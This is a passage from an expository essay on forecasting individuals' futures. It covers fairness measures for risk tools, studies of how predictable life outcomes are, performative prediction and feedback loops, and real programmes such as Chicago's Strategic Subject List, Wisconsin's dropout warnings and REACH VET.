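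The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a more general defence of calibration, using an imaginary case. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. This seems unfair to no one. The people are then split between two rooms, with 100 in each. In the east room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the west room, the chances are 60% and 40%. About 50 coins land tails in each room, but the predictor wrongly predicts heads for about five of those in the east room and 20 in the west. The false positive rates are therefore about 10% and 40%, although the predictor treats everyone identically. In Hedden's version of the case, the predictor fails ten of the 11 fairness measures he examined and meets only calibration.

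Unequal false positive rates therefore don't prove that a predictor is unfair. Viganò and colleagues accept this in their reply to Hedden. They object that each of his coins has its own true probability, whereas COMPAS estimated a defendant's risk from thousands of other defendants. They think judging a person this way needs a justification, which may include spreading the harm of wrong classifications proportionately between groups. Equal error rates could be one way to do that, though they don't claim to know which measure is right. Their reply leaves open whether ProPublica's complaint is correct.

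### Complaints that apply to facts as well

Some of these complaints would remain if institutions stopped using forecasts and relied only on facts such as arrests. Suppose Northside and Southside each have 1,000 residents, 10% of whom carry illegal drugs. Police search 20% of the residents of Northside and 5% of those of Southside, without knowing who is carrying drugs. They will arrest about 20 people in Northside and five in Southside. Every arrest is an observed fact, and everyone arrested was carrying drugs. But an employer who turned away anyone with a drug arrest would reject four times as many people from Northside, even without using a forecast.

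This is partly a problem of control. The people with drugs could have left them at home, but they couldn't choose how often the police searched their district. Jorgensen therefore excludes previous police contact as a factor, even though it is a fact about the person. Secret rules are just as objectionable when they rely on facts, because people can't avoid a factor they don't know about.

Rules based on observed facts can also have unequal false positive rates. Chouldechova's equation applies to any way of sorting people into two groups. If a judge ignored the risk score and detained everyone with two or more earlier arrests, that rule would have its own false positive rate for each race, and the same conflict would arise. Judging someone by their sex can also be unfair when the judgment concerns the present, for example if an employer assumes that a woman can't lift heavy boxes.

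The complaint about being penalized for other people's conduct applies more specifically to predictions and other inferences. If a court punishes a man for an assault he committed, it doesn't matter how often people like him commit assaults. If it then keeps him in prison longer because 45% of men with his record reoffend, he is losing his freedom partly because of what other men did. Predictive privacy also concerns inferences and forecasts, not facts that a person has chosen to disclose.

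Arrests also affect the COMPAS figures in a way that neither side's test can detect, because ProPublica and Northpointe both used rearrest to decide whether a prediction was right. A man whom COMPAS flagged counts as a false positive if he commits another crime without getting caught, and as a correct prediction if police arrest him for a crime he didn't commit.

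## How well an individual's future can be predicted

The argument over COMPAS was about which people a tool's mistakes affect. The number of mistakes depends largely on how predictable people's lives are. Most researchers had tested this predictability on only a few outcomes at a time, but Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested it on 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*.

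Cantrell and colleagues used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. The data covered each family at the child's birth and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and included more than 15,000 features, or facts that a model can use. Cantrell and colleagues tried to predict outcomes at age 15, such as the household's income, whether the child had ever been suspended from school, and how often the child ate breakfast on school days. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the best, and measured its accuracy on families whose data they had not used to train or choose it.

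### Hundreds of outcomes at age 15

Their measure of accuracy was R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

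To see what an R² of 0.03 means, suppose schools suspend 20% of teenagers. Guessing 20% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If a model correctly divides the teenagers into two equal halves, one with a 27% risk and the other with 13%, the error falls only to about 0.155, so R² is 1 − 0.155/0.16, or about 0.03.

Even this weak forecast has some use. A school with enough mentors for half its pupils could reach about two-thirds of those heading for suspension by mentoring the riskier half. But a forecast can change a threshold decision only if the threshold lies between the risks it assigns. If mentoring were cheap enough to be worth offering at a 10% risk, the school should offer it to everyone and wouldn't need the model. Both halves are also far below the 91% risk that the earlier example required for punishment.

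Most of the accuracy that Cantrell and colleagues did find didn't depend on complex models. They compared each winning model with a regression on a single feature, whichever was most closely related to the outcome, and the median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. The outcomes at the top of the list were mostly physical traits and family circumstances that tend to last:

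| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the best model |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents are married to each other | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Weight | 0.56 |
| Household income in the past year | 0.53 |

Complex models predicted height no better than a simple regression that used two facts, the child's sex and how tall the child had been at nine compared with other children. Both scored 0.62. The complex models had at first looked like a success because the researchers' first regression, which used only the child's sex, scored 0.33.

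These results extend those of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes from the same study. The organisers reported in 2020 that nobody predicted any of the outcomes very accurately, and that the best entries were only modestly better than a four-variable regression designed by an expert. Now that the result holds for most of 484 outcomes, it seems less likely that the organisers happened to choose six difficult ones.

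This evidence comes from only one survey. Cantrell and colleagues analysed 2,121 families, half of the sample, and kept the other half for a later check. They used standard methods rather than newer ones such as tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables of data. They also predicted six years ahead, whereas social services often need forecasts for the next few weeks or months. The test was easier than real use in one respect, though, because all the children were about the same age, so the models never had to predict for a later generation whose lives might follow different patterns.

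### National registers and medical records

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued more optimistically, in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, that accurate predictions about individuals are possible if the data are detailed enough. Denmark's national registers record people's jobs, salaries, addresses and hospital diagnoses, often to the day. The researchers turned eight years of these records into sequences that resemble sentences and used them to train life2vec, a transformer model like those behind chatbots.

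Life2vec estimated which adults aged 55 or younger would die in the four years after January 2016. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, about 11% better than the methods the researchers compared it with. That is a good score for a difficult problem, since few people of that age die, but the model still made many errors. The researchers looked at five people who died despite a very low predicted risk. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. The rules for using the Danish data forbid using life2vec to make automated decisions about individuals, and its developers describe it as a research prototype.

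The best-known model of this type for illness is Delphi-2M, described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained it on the records of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a British research database, to predict when someone will develop each of more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC was 0.76. Roughly, if one person went on to get a disease and another of similar age and the same sex didn't, the model gave the first person the higher risk about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average fell to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years away, and to 0.67 when the researchers applied the model unchanged to 1.9 million people in Denmark.

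Ranking two people by risk is easier than predicting what will happen to one of them. Shmatko and colleagues also had Delphi-2M simulate the futures of more than 63,000 people from their records up to the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were right, and 20 years later fewer than 14% were. Predictions based on age and sex alone would have been right 12–13% of the time. The researchers caution that chance strongly influences the forecasts and that each forecast is compatible with a range of outcomes for the person.

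More records don't always make predictions better. A single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than the model Delphi-2M did. Delphi-2M had also learned patterns that came from how the database was compiled. It predicted blood poisoning at eight times the usual rate for people whose data included any other hospital records. This is probably partly because hospitals make 93% of blood poisoning diagnoses and the database lacks hospital records for some people.

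Newer models learn from more patients or more types of data. *TWICE* (2026) describes DT-Transformer, an adaptation of Delphi-2M that predicts the next diagnosis across 896 disease categories and was trained on data from 1.7 million patients in one American health system. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) compares a model that combines several types of health data with a prediction from age, sex and body mass index. For chronic kidney disease, the combined model scored 0.834 and the simpler prediction 0.744. The gain for dementia was smaller, from 0.802 to 0.826, and the score for Parkinson's disease fell slightly. A claim that AI can predict illness is therefore of little use unless it names the disease and the simpler method used for comparison.

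*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on people's life histories from long-running surveys. The lives it generates reproduce known patterns, such as the pay gap between men and women and the income loss many mothers experience. A model can reproduce those averages without accurately predicting which mothers will lose income.

### Asking people what they plan to do

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues organised a competition to test whether the scale and detail of national registers give a model a large advantage over one trained on a small survey (*Births are difficult to predict*, 2026). In the competition, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The registers covered the work, income, homes and families of nearly six million people. The survey data included only 987 people with known outcomes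 for training, but also covered their health, values and relationships, and whether and when they wanted children.

| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Share of those people whom the model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of predicted births that happened | 55% | 91% |
| F1, which combines the two rows above | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Part of the survey model's lead is misleading, because a high F1 is easier to achieve when more people have children. When Sivak and colleagues made that proportion equal for both models, the survey model scored 0.63 against 0.59, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they ran both models on the same people, the survey model still made smaller errors.

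The survey's main advantage was its question about plans. A simple regression using only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and most of the models that competitors built from the whole survey scored no higher. When the organisers retrained models without that answer, the models did much worse. Using the registers, one team adapted life2vec and another trained a language model on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method.

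Asking people about their plans can work better than inferring them from millions of records. Couples who have decided to try for a baby and students who plan to move to another city know something that no register yet contains. An institution that wants to help them could often just ask. They would then know what it believes about them and could correct it if their plans changed.

Asking people about their future works less well when an honest answer would harm them, as it would a defendant planning a burglary. People also don't know everything about their own futures. Among 337 partnered women who said they didn't expect another child, 12 had one within three years. The best survey model also predicted births better than people's stated plans alone, and adding the register model's predictions raised the score of one version from 0.63 to 0.68. For a supportive service, the best method may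 be to ask people first and, if they agree, use records to fill the gaps.

### Language models at parole hearings

Older risk tools use facts that fit into a table, such as age and number of convictions. Language models can also use what a person says. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, tested whether this helps to predict rearrest. They gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and compared the models' risk assessments with those of a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases, with 91 variables from official records for each case.

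OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than the conventional model, though nobody had trained it specifically to predict arrests. This is notable because formulas have matched or beaten professional judgment since Meehl's time, and GPT-5 worked more like a professional reading a file. But 113 hearings is a small sample, and testing seven models made it more likely that one would come out ahead by luck. The reasons GPT-5 gave also didn't reliably explain its predictions. A prisoner given those reasons might spend a year working on a problem that had little to do with his score.

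How good a model looks also depends on what it is compared with. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) describes an earlier parole model that researchers used to estimate that New York's parole board could safely have more than doubled its release rate. So a conventional model may already predict better than a parole board, and GPT-5 may predict better than both.

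*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a less encouraging test of GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model than GPT-5. The researchers gave it ordinary facts about defendants in table form. Those facts alone predicted very little about reoffending, and the model's predictions added nothing. GPT-5 may have done better partly because it is a stronger model and partly because a transcript contains a person's own account of his life and plans. If the transcripts made the difference, the result fits the Dutch one, since people at a hearing are also asked about themselves.

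### When equally accurate models disagree

A model's accuracy is measured across many people, so two equally accurate models can disagree about one person. Suppose a prison service has records of 100 people it released. Model A flags everyone under 25 as likely to reoffend, and model B flags everyone with at least three convictions. Even if both models are right about the same number of people, they would disagree about a 22-year-old with one conviction.

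| People released | Number | Reoffended | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, three or more convictions | 20 | 14 | Flags | Flags |
| Under 25, fewer convictions | 20 | 10 | Flags | Doesn't flag |
| 25 or over, three or more convictions | 20 | 10 | Doesn't flag | Flags |
| 25 or over, fewer convictions | 40 | 8 | Doesn't flag | Doesn't flag |

Each model classifies 66 of the 100 people correctly and flags 40 as high risk, 24 of whom reoffended. Yet the two models classify 40 people differently. Model A rates a 22-year-old with one conviction as high risk, while model B rates him as low risk, and the table doesn't show which is right. A model that used both his age and his convictions would give him a 50% risk, which better reflects the uncertainty. But the service could then find other models, just as accurate, that also used his job or his drinking and put his risk above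 or below 50%.

In real cases, two tools can rate the same person's risk differently. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) mentions an Iowa defendant called Gordon, whom one tool rated as high risk for another sexual offence and a second tool rated as average risk.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how common such conflicts are. They used data on more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi has informed parole decisions since 2009. They built 78 models with similar accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, but for about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others. Most of these people were close to the threshold, so their predictions were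 uncertain whichever model the prison service chose.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, because the law should resolve doubt in the defendant's favour. This cut the false positive rate from 43% with single models to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each type of error is. They defend the policy for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the prisoner. A charity using the same models to offer housing could reasonably take each person's highest score instead.

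### What better AI could and couldn't fix

Some errors happen because the model lacks a useful fact or can't use it. The Dutch competitors had no genetic data, and the registers they used left out medical treatment. Better models may also extract more from documents that older tools didn't use, as GPT-5 seems to have done with parole transcripts. Adding more people to the training data helps much less. The best register model in the Dutch competition improved only marginally after about 100,000 training cases, though millions were available. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, which suggests that the records lacked something important about those people.

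Other errors come from chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much chance limits prediction by simulating people whose births depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, whether they wanted a child, and luck. Couples who wanted a child tried continuously, but chance determined whether they conceived in a given month and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Some other couples had a child because their contraception failed. A model given everything about these people except their luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on data like the survey's, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so predictions could improve but not become certain.

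That ceiling could be too low or too high. Biologists may one day explain some of what Sivak and colleagues treated as luck, which would raise the ceiling, though using this knowledge might require data from inside people's cells that nobody is likely to collect. The simulation also left out luck in the rest of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, and including it would lower the ceiling.

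Later events and choices limit prediction further. No record from 2015 could show that a driver would skid on ice in 2018. If a man decides next spring to stop drinking, this year's data can't contain that decision, though a friend who knows him well might see it coming. An institution can also change the outcome by acting on its forecast. When the predicted act is rare, as murder is, even a good model will mostly flag people who would never have committed it.

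Events usually get easier to predict as they get closer. It is hard to predict six years ahead that a woman will have a baby, but a pregnancy test makes it easy six months ahead. But an institution that acts on the test is relying mainly on an observed fact. Waiting for such facts leaves less time to prevent harm, though it makes mistakes less common and gives the person something definite to dispute.

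### Results that would change people's minds

Some people oppose burdens based on forecasts because the forecasts are often wrong. They would have to reconsider if a model, tested on later years, was right about nearly everyone it flagged for a violent crime. Others object because a person can still choose otherwise, and no level of accuracy would change their minds. The Dutch survey model was right about 91% of the births it predicted, which happens to match the earlier threshold for punishment. But that figure comes from only about 60 predictions, and many of those people had probably said they wanted a child.

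Officials may be even worse than models at predicting the same outcomes, so a model's low accuracy doesn't refute the case for forecasting. Cantrell and colleagues compared their models with averages and simple regressions, not with social workers or judges. The case for forecasting would be weakened more if, in a series of trials, officials who used a complex model did no better than officials who used one or two public facts. Defenders of forecasting would then have good reason to choose the simpler rule, which people could understand and challenge.

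People who would allow predictions only for helping people can accept fairly weak forecasts, since an unnecessary offer of help does little harm. They would have less reason to use predictions if asking people what they need worked just as well for directing help. An employment service could test this by randomly assigning job seekers to counsellors who start from either a risk score or a short conversation.

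The Dutch result gives some support to the view that people should hear a forecast and then decide for themselves, because people's own plans were so informative. That support would disappear if models could regularly predict people's choices better than they could themselves, without any input from them. The developer of an AI assistant could study this with users who are deciding whether to send an angry email. Before each user decides, the developer would record her estimate and the model's estimate of how likely she is to regret sending it, then ask her a month later whether she does. If the model's estimates proved more accurate, users would have more reason to take them into account, but the model still wouldn't have their permission to decide for them.

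## What acting on a prediction does to the person and to the prediction

The researchers who forecast Dutch births could test their models fairly because nobody had acted on the forecasts. Banks, schools and police forces rarely can, because they act on their predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it thinks he is likely to default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so he becomes more likely to default. The paper calls such a prediction performative, meaning that acting on it changes the outcome it predicts.

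### How a model shapes its own data

The bank's forecasts affect its data in four steps:

1. The bank trains a model on old loans and starts using it.
2. Borrowers with worse forecasts get higher interest rates, and some default because of them.
3. The bank adds these defaults to its records.
4. It then judges the model, and trains the next one, on records that the model helped to produce.

Suppose a bank gives its lowest interest rate to people with a forecast default risk of zero, and 10% of a group of borrowers would default at that rate. Each percentage point of forecast risk raises the group's interest rate enough to add half a point to its actual risk. The first model forecasts 10%, and the bank retrains it after each round of loans.

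| Round | Forecast | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

At 20% the forecast stops changing, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that has reached this point performatively stable, and define it as follows:

θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θₛ)

Here θ stands for a model's settings, Z for the facts about a person together with their outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the size of the model's error about that person. D(θₛ) is the population that results when the bank uses the model θₛ, and "argmin" means the settings with the smallest average error. A stable model is the best one for the population that its own use produces, so retraining it on that population gives the same model.

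The bank's final forecast is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared forecasts with defaults would find nothing wrong. But half of those defaults would not have happened if the bank had charged its lowest interest rate.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one the bank could use. Forecasting 20% gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank forecast 0% for everyone, every borrower would get the lowest rate, only 10% would default, and the error would be 0.10. That forecast is too low, but it produces a population that is easier to predict. If interest rates had a stronger effect, so that each point in the forecast added 0.9 points to the risk, the most accurate forecast would be 100% for everyone. Every borrower would then default, and the error would be zero. The bank therefore can't use accuracy to decide which of these populations it should want.

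Using a model can also change the facts that go into it, for example when applicants close old accounts to look safer. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard definition covers both kinds of change.

### Why a prevented event looks like a mistake

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes forecasts that fulfil themselves, like the bank's, from forecasts that make themselves inaccurate. In medicine, the second kind is often the aim. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it, and that their success can make the model look worse.

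Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 100 patients a 60% risk of a bad fall at home. Nurses visit every patient flagged as above 50%, and the visits halve the risk, so 30 patients fall instead of 60. The model's positive predictive value appears to drop from 60% to 30%, because in the records the 30 patients who would have fallen without a visit look the same as false positives. If the visits had prevented every fall, all 100 flags would look wrong, and the hospital couldn't tell from its records whether the visits had worked or the model was useless.

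Retraining makes this worse. The next model estimates these patients' risk at 30%, which is below the threshold, so the nurses stop visiting and 60 patients fall. The model after that estimates the risk at 60% again, and the visits resume. The models never stabilize because a small change in a forecast near the threshold causes a large change in what happens to patients. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if changing the model changes the population only slightly, given some technical conditions on how errors are measured. Many institutions use thresholds, which can make the population change too much for this result to apply.

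### Two districts with the same crime

Police forecasts can go wrong even if they change nobody's behaviour, because police mostly discover crime where they look for it. Suppose two districts, Eastfield and Westfield, have equal amounts of crime, and a patrol in either one discovers one crime every ten days. By chance, the records start with 11 crimes in Eastfield and 10 in Westfield. The police have one patrol and send it each day to the district with more recorded crime.

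| Days since the start | Recorded in Eastfield | Recorded in Westfield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 21 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 10 |

After 1,000 days, Eastfield has 11 times as much recorded crime as Westfield. Each crime discovered in Eastfield seems to confirm the forecast, and no officer is in Westfield to find evidence against it.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a less crude rule, under which a district with 60% of the recorded crime has a 60% chance of getting the patrol each day. The police still never learn that the two districts are the same. If each district starts with one recorded crime, Eastfield's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. If patrols discover crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the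 second, although it has only about 52% of the crime.

Real police forces also hear about crime from residents, wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues conclude that these reports weaken the feedback without removing it. By their formula, if residents' reports match the true crime rates and get a tenth of the weight in the data, the district with slightly less crime receives 38% of the patrols instead of none. If reports get half the weight, it receives 46%, close to its 48% share of crime. So runaway feedback is mainly a danger for crimes that residents seldom report, such as drug possession. In the Eastfield example, the police could also avoid it by counting discoveries per patrol instead of in total, as long as they kept sending some patrols to both districts.

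### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, Chicago's police gave local commanders a list of 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of involvement in gun violence, based on who had been arrested with whom. The commanders decided for themselves what to do about the listed people in their districts.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation evaluation of this pilot, compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. The two groups were about equally likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the researchers found no effect on the city's homicide rate. But police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects in unsolved cases.

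If they did, the forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the police would count an arrest for a shooting as involvement in gun violence. The evaluation can't prove this, since people on the list may have been more dangerous in ways the matching missed. The evidence on forecasts about places is more mixed. Saunders and colleagues mention two field experiments, one that reduced crime and one that didn't.

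Chicago expanded its list anyway, and by July 2018 the police had scored 399,412 people, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). They scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, even for minor offences, but nobody who had been shot but never arrested. They left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for 16.3%.

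Officers were supposed to use the scores partly to visit people and connect them with social services. But as in Pasco County, support came with a threat, because anyone who received a visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them later. The department stopped using the scores on 1 November 2019, and nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Chicago's programme had poor data and no agreed response, so we can learn little from its failure about what a good forecast could do. Wisconsin had good forecasts from its Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, which estimated how likely each student in the years around the start of high school was to graduate on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that 97% of the students it rated as low-risk graduated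 on time, compared with 70% of those it rated as high-risk.

To learn whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cut-off between risk categories. Students with scores of 78 and 79 are much the same, but their schools might see different labels. If students just on the high-risk side graduate more often, the likely reason is how their schools responded to the label. They estimated that the high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase, so the warnings may have done nothing.

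A 2014 trial in schools by the US Department of Education also had disappointing results. About half of 73 schools, chosen at random, introduced a warning system. After a year, they had slightly fewer students who were often absent than the other schools, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades.

One possible reason is that schools knew who was at risk but didn't have the money or guidance to help. Labeling students as at risk could also harm them. *Lost in Translation* (2022), which draws on interviews with education researchers, warns that if a model predicts a student won't graduate, a teacher might give more time to other students. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former Milwaukee student said of the label that "you're not even giving them a chance". Nobody seems to have measured how common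 these effects were.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and facts about schools and districts were about as good as the full model at identifying students who needed help. Directing money to those schools would have been cheaper and easier to explain. They caution that this might not work in a place like New York City, where the population is distributed differently. The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it considered the system's future, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

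### REACH VET

REACH VET, a programme run by the US Veterans Health Administration since 2017, has a clearer plan for acting on its predictions. Each month a model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each medical centre with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator informs these patients' clinicians, who review their treatment, contact the patients and can help them write a safety plan for a crisis.

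Evaluating the programme is difficult because people usually enter the highest-risk group at a bad time, and many would improve anyway. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) therefore made two further comparisons, one with patients whose risk was just below the cut-off and one with patients the same model identified in records from before the programme existed. The table shows the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt from the six months before the model identified them to the six months after.

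| | Highest 0.1% | Next group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme existed | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the programme's effect at a fall of 10 percentage points. The fuller comparison puts it at 2 points, or 5 after adjusting for age and sex. The size of the effect is uncertain because the adjustment changes it so much. Patients in the programme also completed about one extra appointment for every three people, and their chance of getting a new safety plan rose by about 8 points. McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths.

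Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, followed more patients for up to two years and again found no clear effect on deaths. For suicide over two years, they estimated a hazard ratio of 0.92, where 1 means no effect, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. The programme's effect on the suicide rate could therefore have been anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a quarter. Suicide is rare even in the highest-risk group, where about 0.3% of patients in the earlier evaluation died by suicide within six months. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients.

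Nobody yet knows whether REACH VET saves lives. The Veterans Health Administration can still reasonably continue it, because a call and a safety plan burden people very little and the evidence on suicide attempts is encouraging. The same evidence would be a poor reason to hospitalise anyone against their will.

### When people need different kinds of help

An accurate forecast can also be a poor guide to action because it doesn't show what a person needs. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proves this in a simple mathematical model. In one example, some students leave college because they lack money, and others because they haven't learned the maths their courses require.

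Suppose a college has 1,600 students. A quarter of them lack money and a quarter lack the maths, independently of each other, and only students with neither problem return for a second year. Then 900 students will return, 300 will leave because of money alone, 300 because of maths alone, and 100 because of both. The college can offer tutoring, which fixes only the maths problem.

| What the college knows | Students it tutors | Students who return because of it | Tutoring that changes nothing |
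|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| Who fails a maths test | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Who lacks maths but has enough money | 300 | 300 | 0 |

A perfect forecast of who will leave is the least useful of the three. The maths test misses the 300 students whose only problem is money, so it predicts who will leave less accurately, but it is a better guide to whom to tutor.

Liu and colleagues' model assumes that a college understands exactly what causes students to leave and can give each student only one kind of help. They prove that, in this model, an outcome forecast is the most useful single thing for the college to know only if one action would work for everyone at risk. In practice, forecasts made from existing records may be much cheaper than testing every student, so a college could use one to decide whom to test first.

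*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that data-driven advising at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. Liu and colleagues mention the university as an example of predicting specific problems that advisers can address.

### Choosing when an AI has predicted your choice

People can also change their behaviour because they know that someone has made a prediction about them, even if they never learn what it is. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (March 2026), Naito and Shirado tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem. Each participant could take two boxes or only the second one. The first always contained $1. The researchers said that the second contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had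 predicted that they would take both.

The contents of the boxes were fixed before people chose, so taking both always paid $1 more. But someone who believes the AI has predicted her choice correctly may think that taking only the second box will get her the $3.

In the first experiment, 41% of people took only the second box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and 15%. No AI had predicted anything, so these people gave up a dollar for nothing. Their choice may still have been rational, because with a very accurate predictor, most people who took one box would leave with $3 and most who took both with $1. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right in that case.

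Another 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the "AI" predicted every time that they would take both boxes. Its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, although the prediction never changed. Naito and Shirado call this self-fulfilling. A simpler explanation is that people noticed the second box was always empty and started taking both. Either way, an auditor looking only at the accuracy figures would have thought the system was improving.

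The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In imaginary situations such as a job interview, 11% of people made the equivalent of the one-box choice when nobody had predicted their decision, compared with 27% when an AI had and 37% when a human expert had. Naito and Shirado don't claim that the results carry over directly to everyday life, where more than a few dollars is at stake. Still, the results suggest that telling people a forecast can change their decision. An assistant may change what its user wants gradually, but these participants changed their choices after reading one short description of a prediction.

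### What to test before acting

An institution needs to know two things before it acts on a score: what would happen to people if it did nothing, and whether its action changes that. One randomized trial can answer both questions. Suppose a college's model gives 1,000 students a 40% risk of dropping out, and the college has 500 places on an advising programme. It draws lots for the places, with these results:

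| Students with a 40% forecast | Number | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't get a place | 500 | 200 |
| Got a place | 500 | 150 |

The college had only 500 advising places for 1,000 students, so allocating them by lottery didn't reduce the number of students who got help. About 40% of the students without a place left, as the model had forecast, compared with about 30% of those who were advised, so advising prevented about 50 dropouts. If the college had advised all 1,000 students, about 300 would have left, and it couldn't have known whether advising had worked or the model had overestimated the risk. Offering some more places to students chosen by a simple rule, such as failing a maths course, would show whether the college needed the model's score.

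The trial has to include the staff who will use the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an experiment in which some employment caseworkers received recommendations for the programme expected to help each person most, and largely ignored them. This kind of prediction is sensible by Liu and colleagues' standard, but it can't help anyone if caseworkers don't use it. Institutions should also keep a small, randomly chosen comparison group after they adopt a system, because people may respond differently once they are used to it. If going without the help would be dangerous, the comparison group could still get the usual care.

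Trials of punitive uses are harder to justify. A court can't jail people at random who would otherwise go free to find out whether jail prevents crime. It could start with people it would otherwise detain and release some of them at random, which would put the public at some risk but burden no defendant more than usual. If that is unacceptable too, researchers can compare strict and lenient judges, as in the New York bail study.

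## Predictions about future health and mental capacity

People seldom object when medicine acts on forecasts, partly because doctors can often run trials that a court would find hard to justify. For example, doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to people who feel well because a calculation shows that they might have a heart attack or stroke years later.

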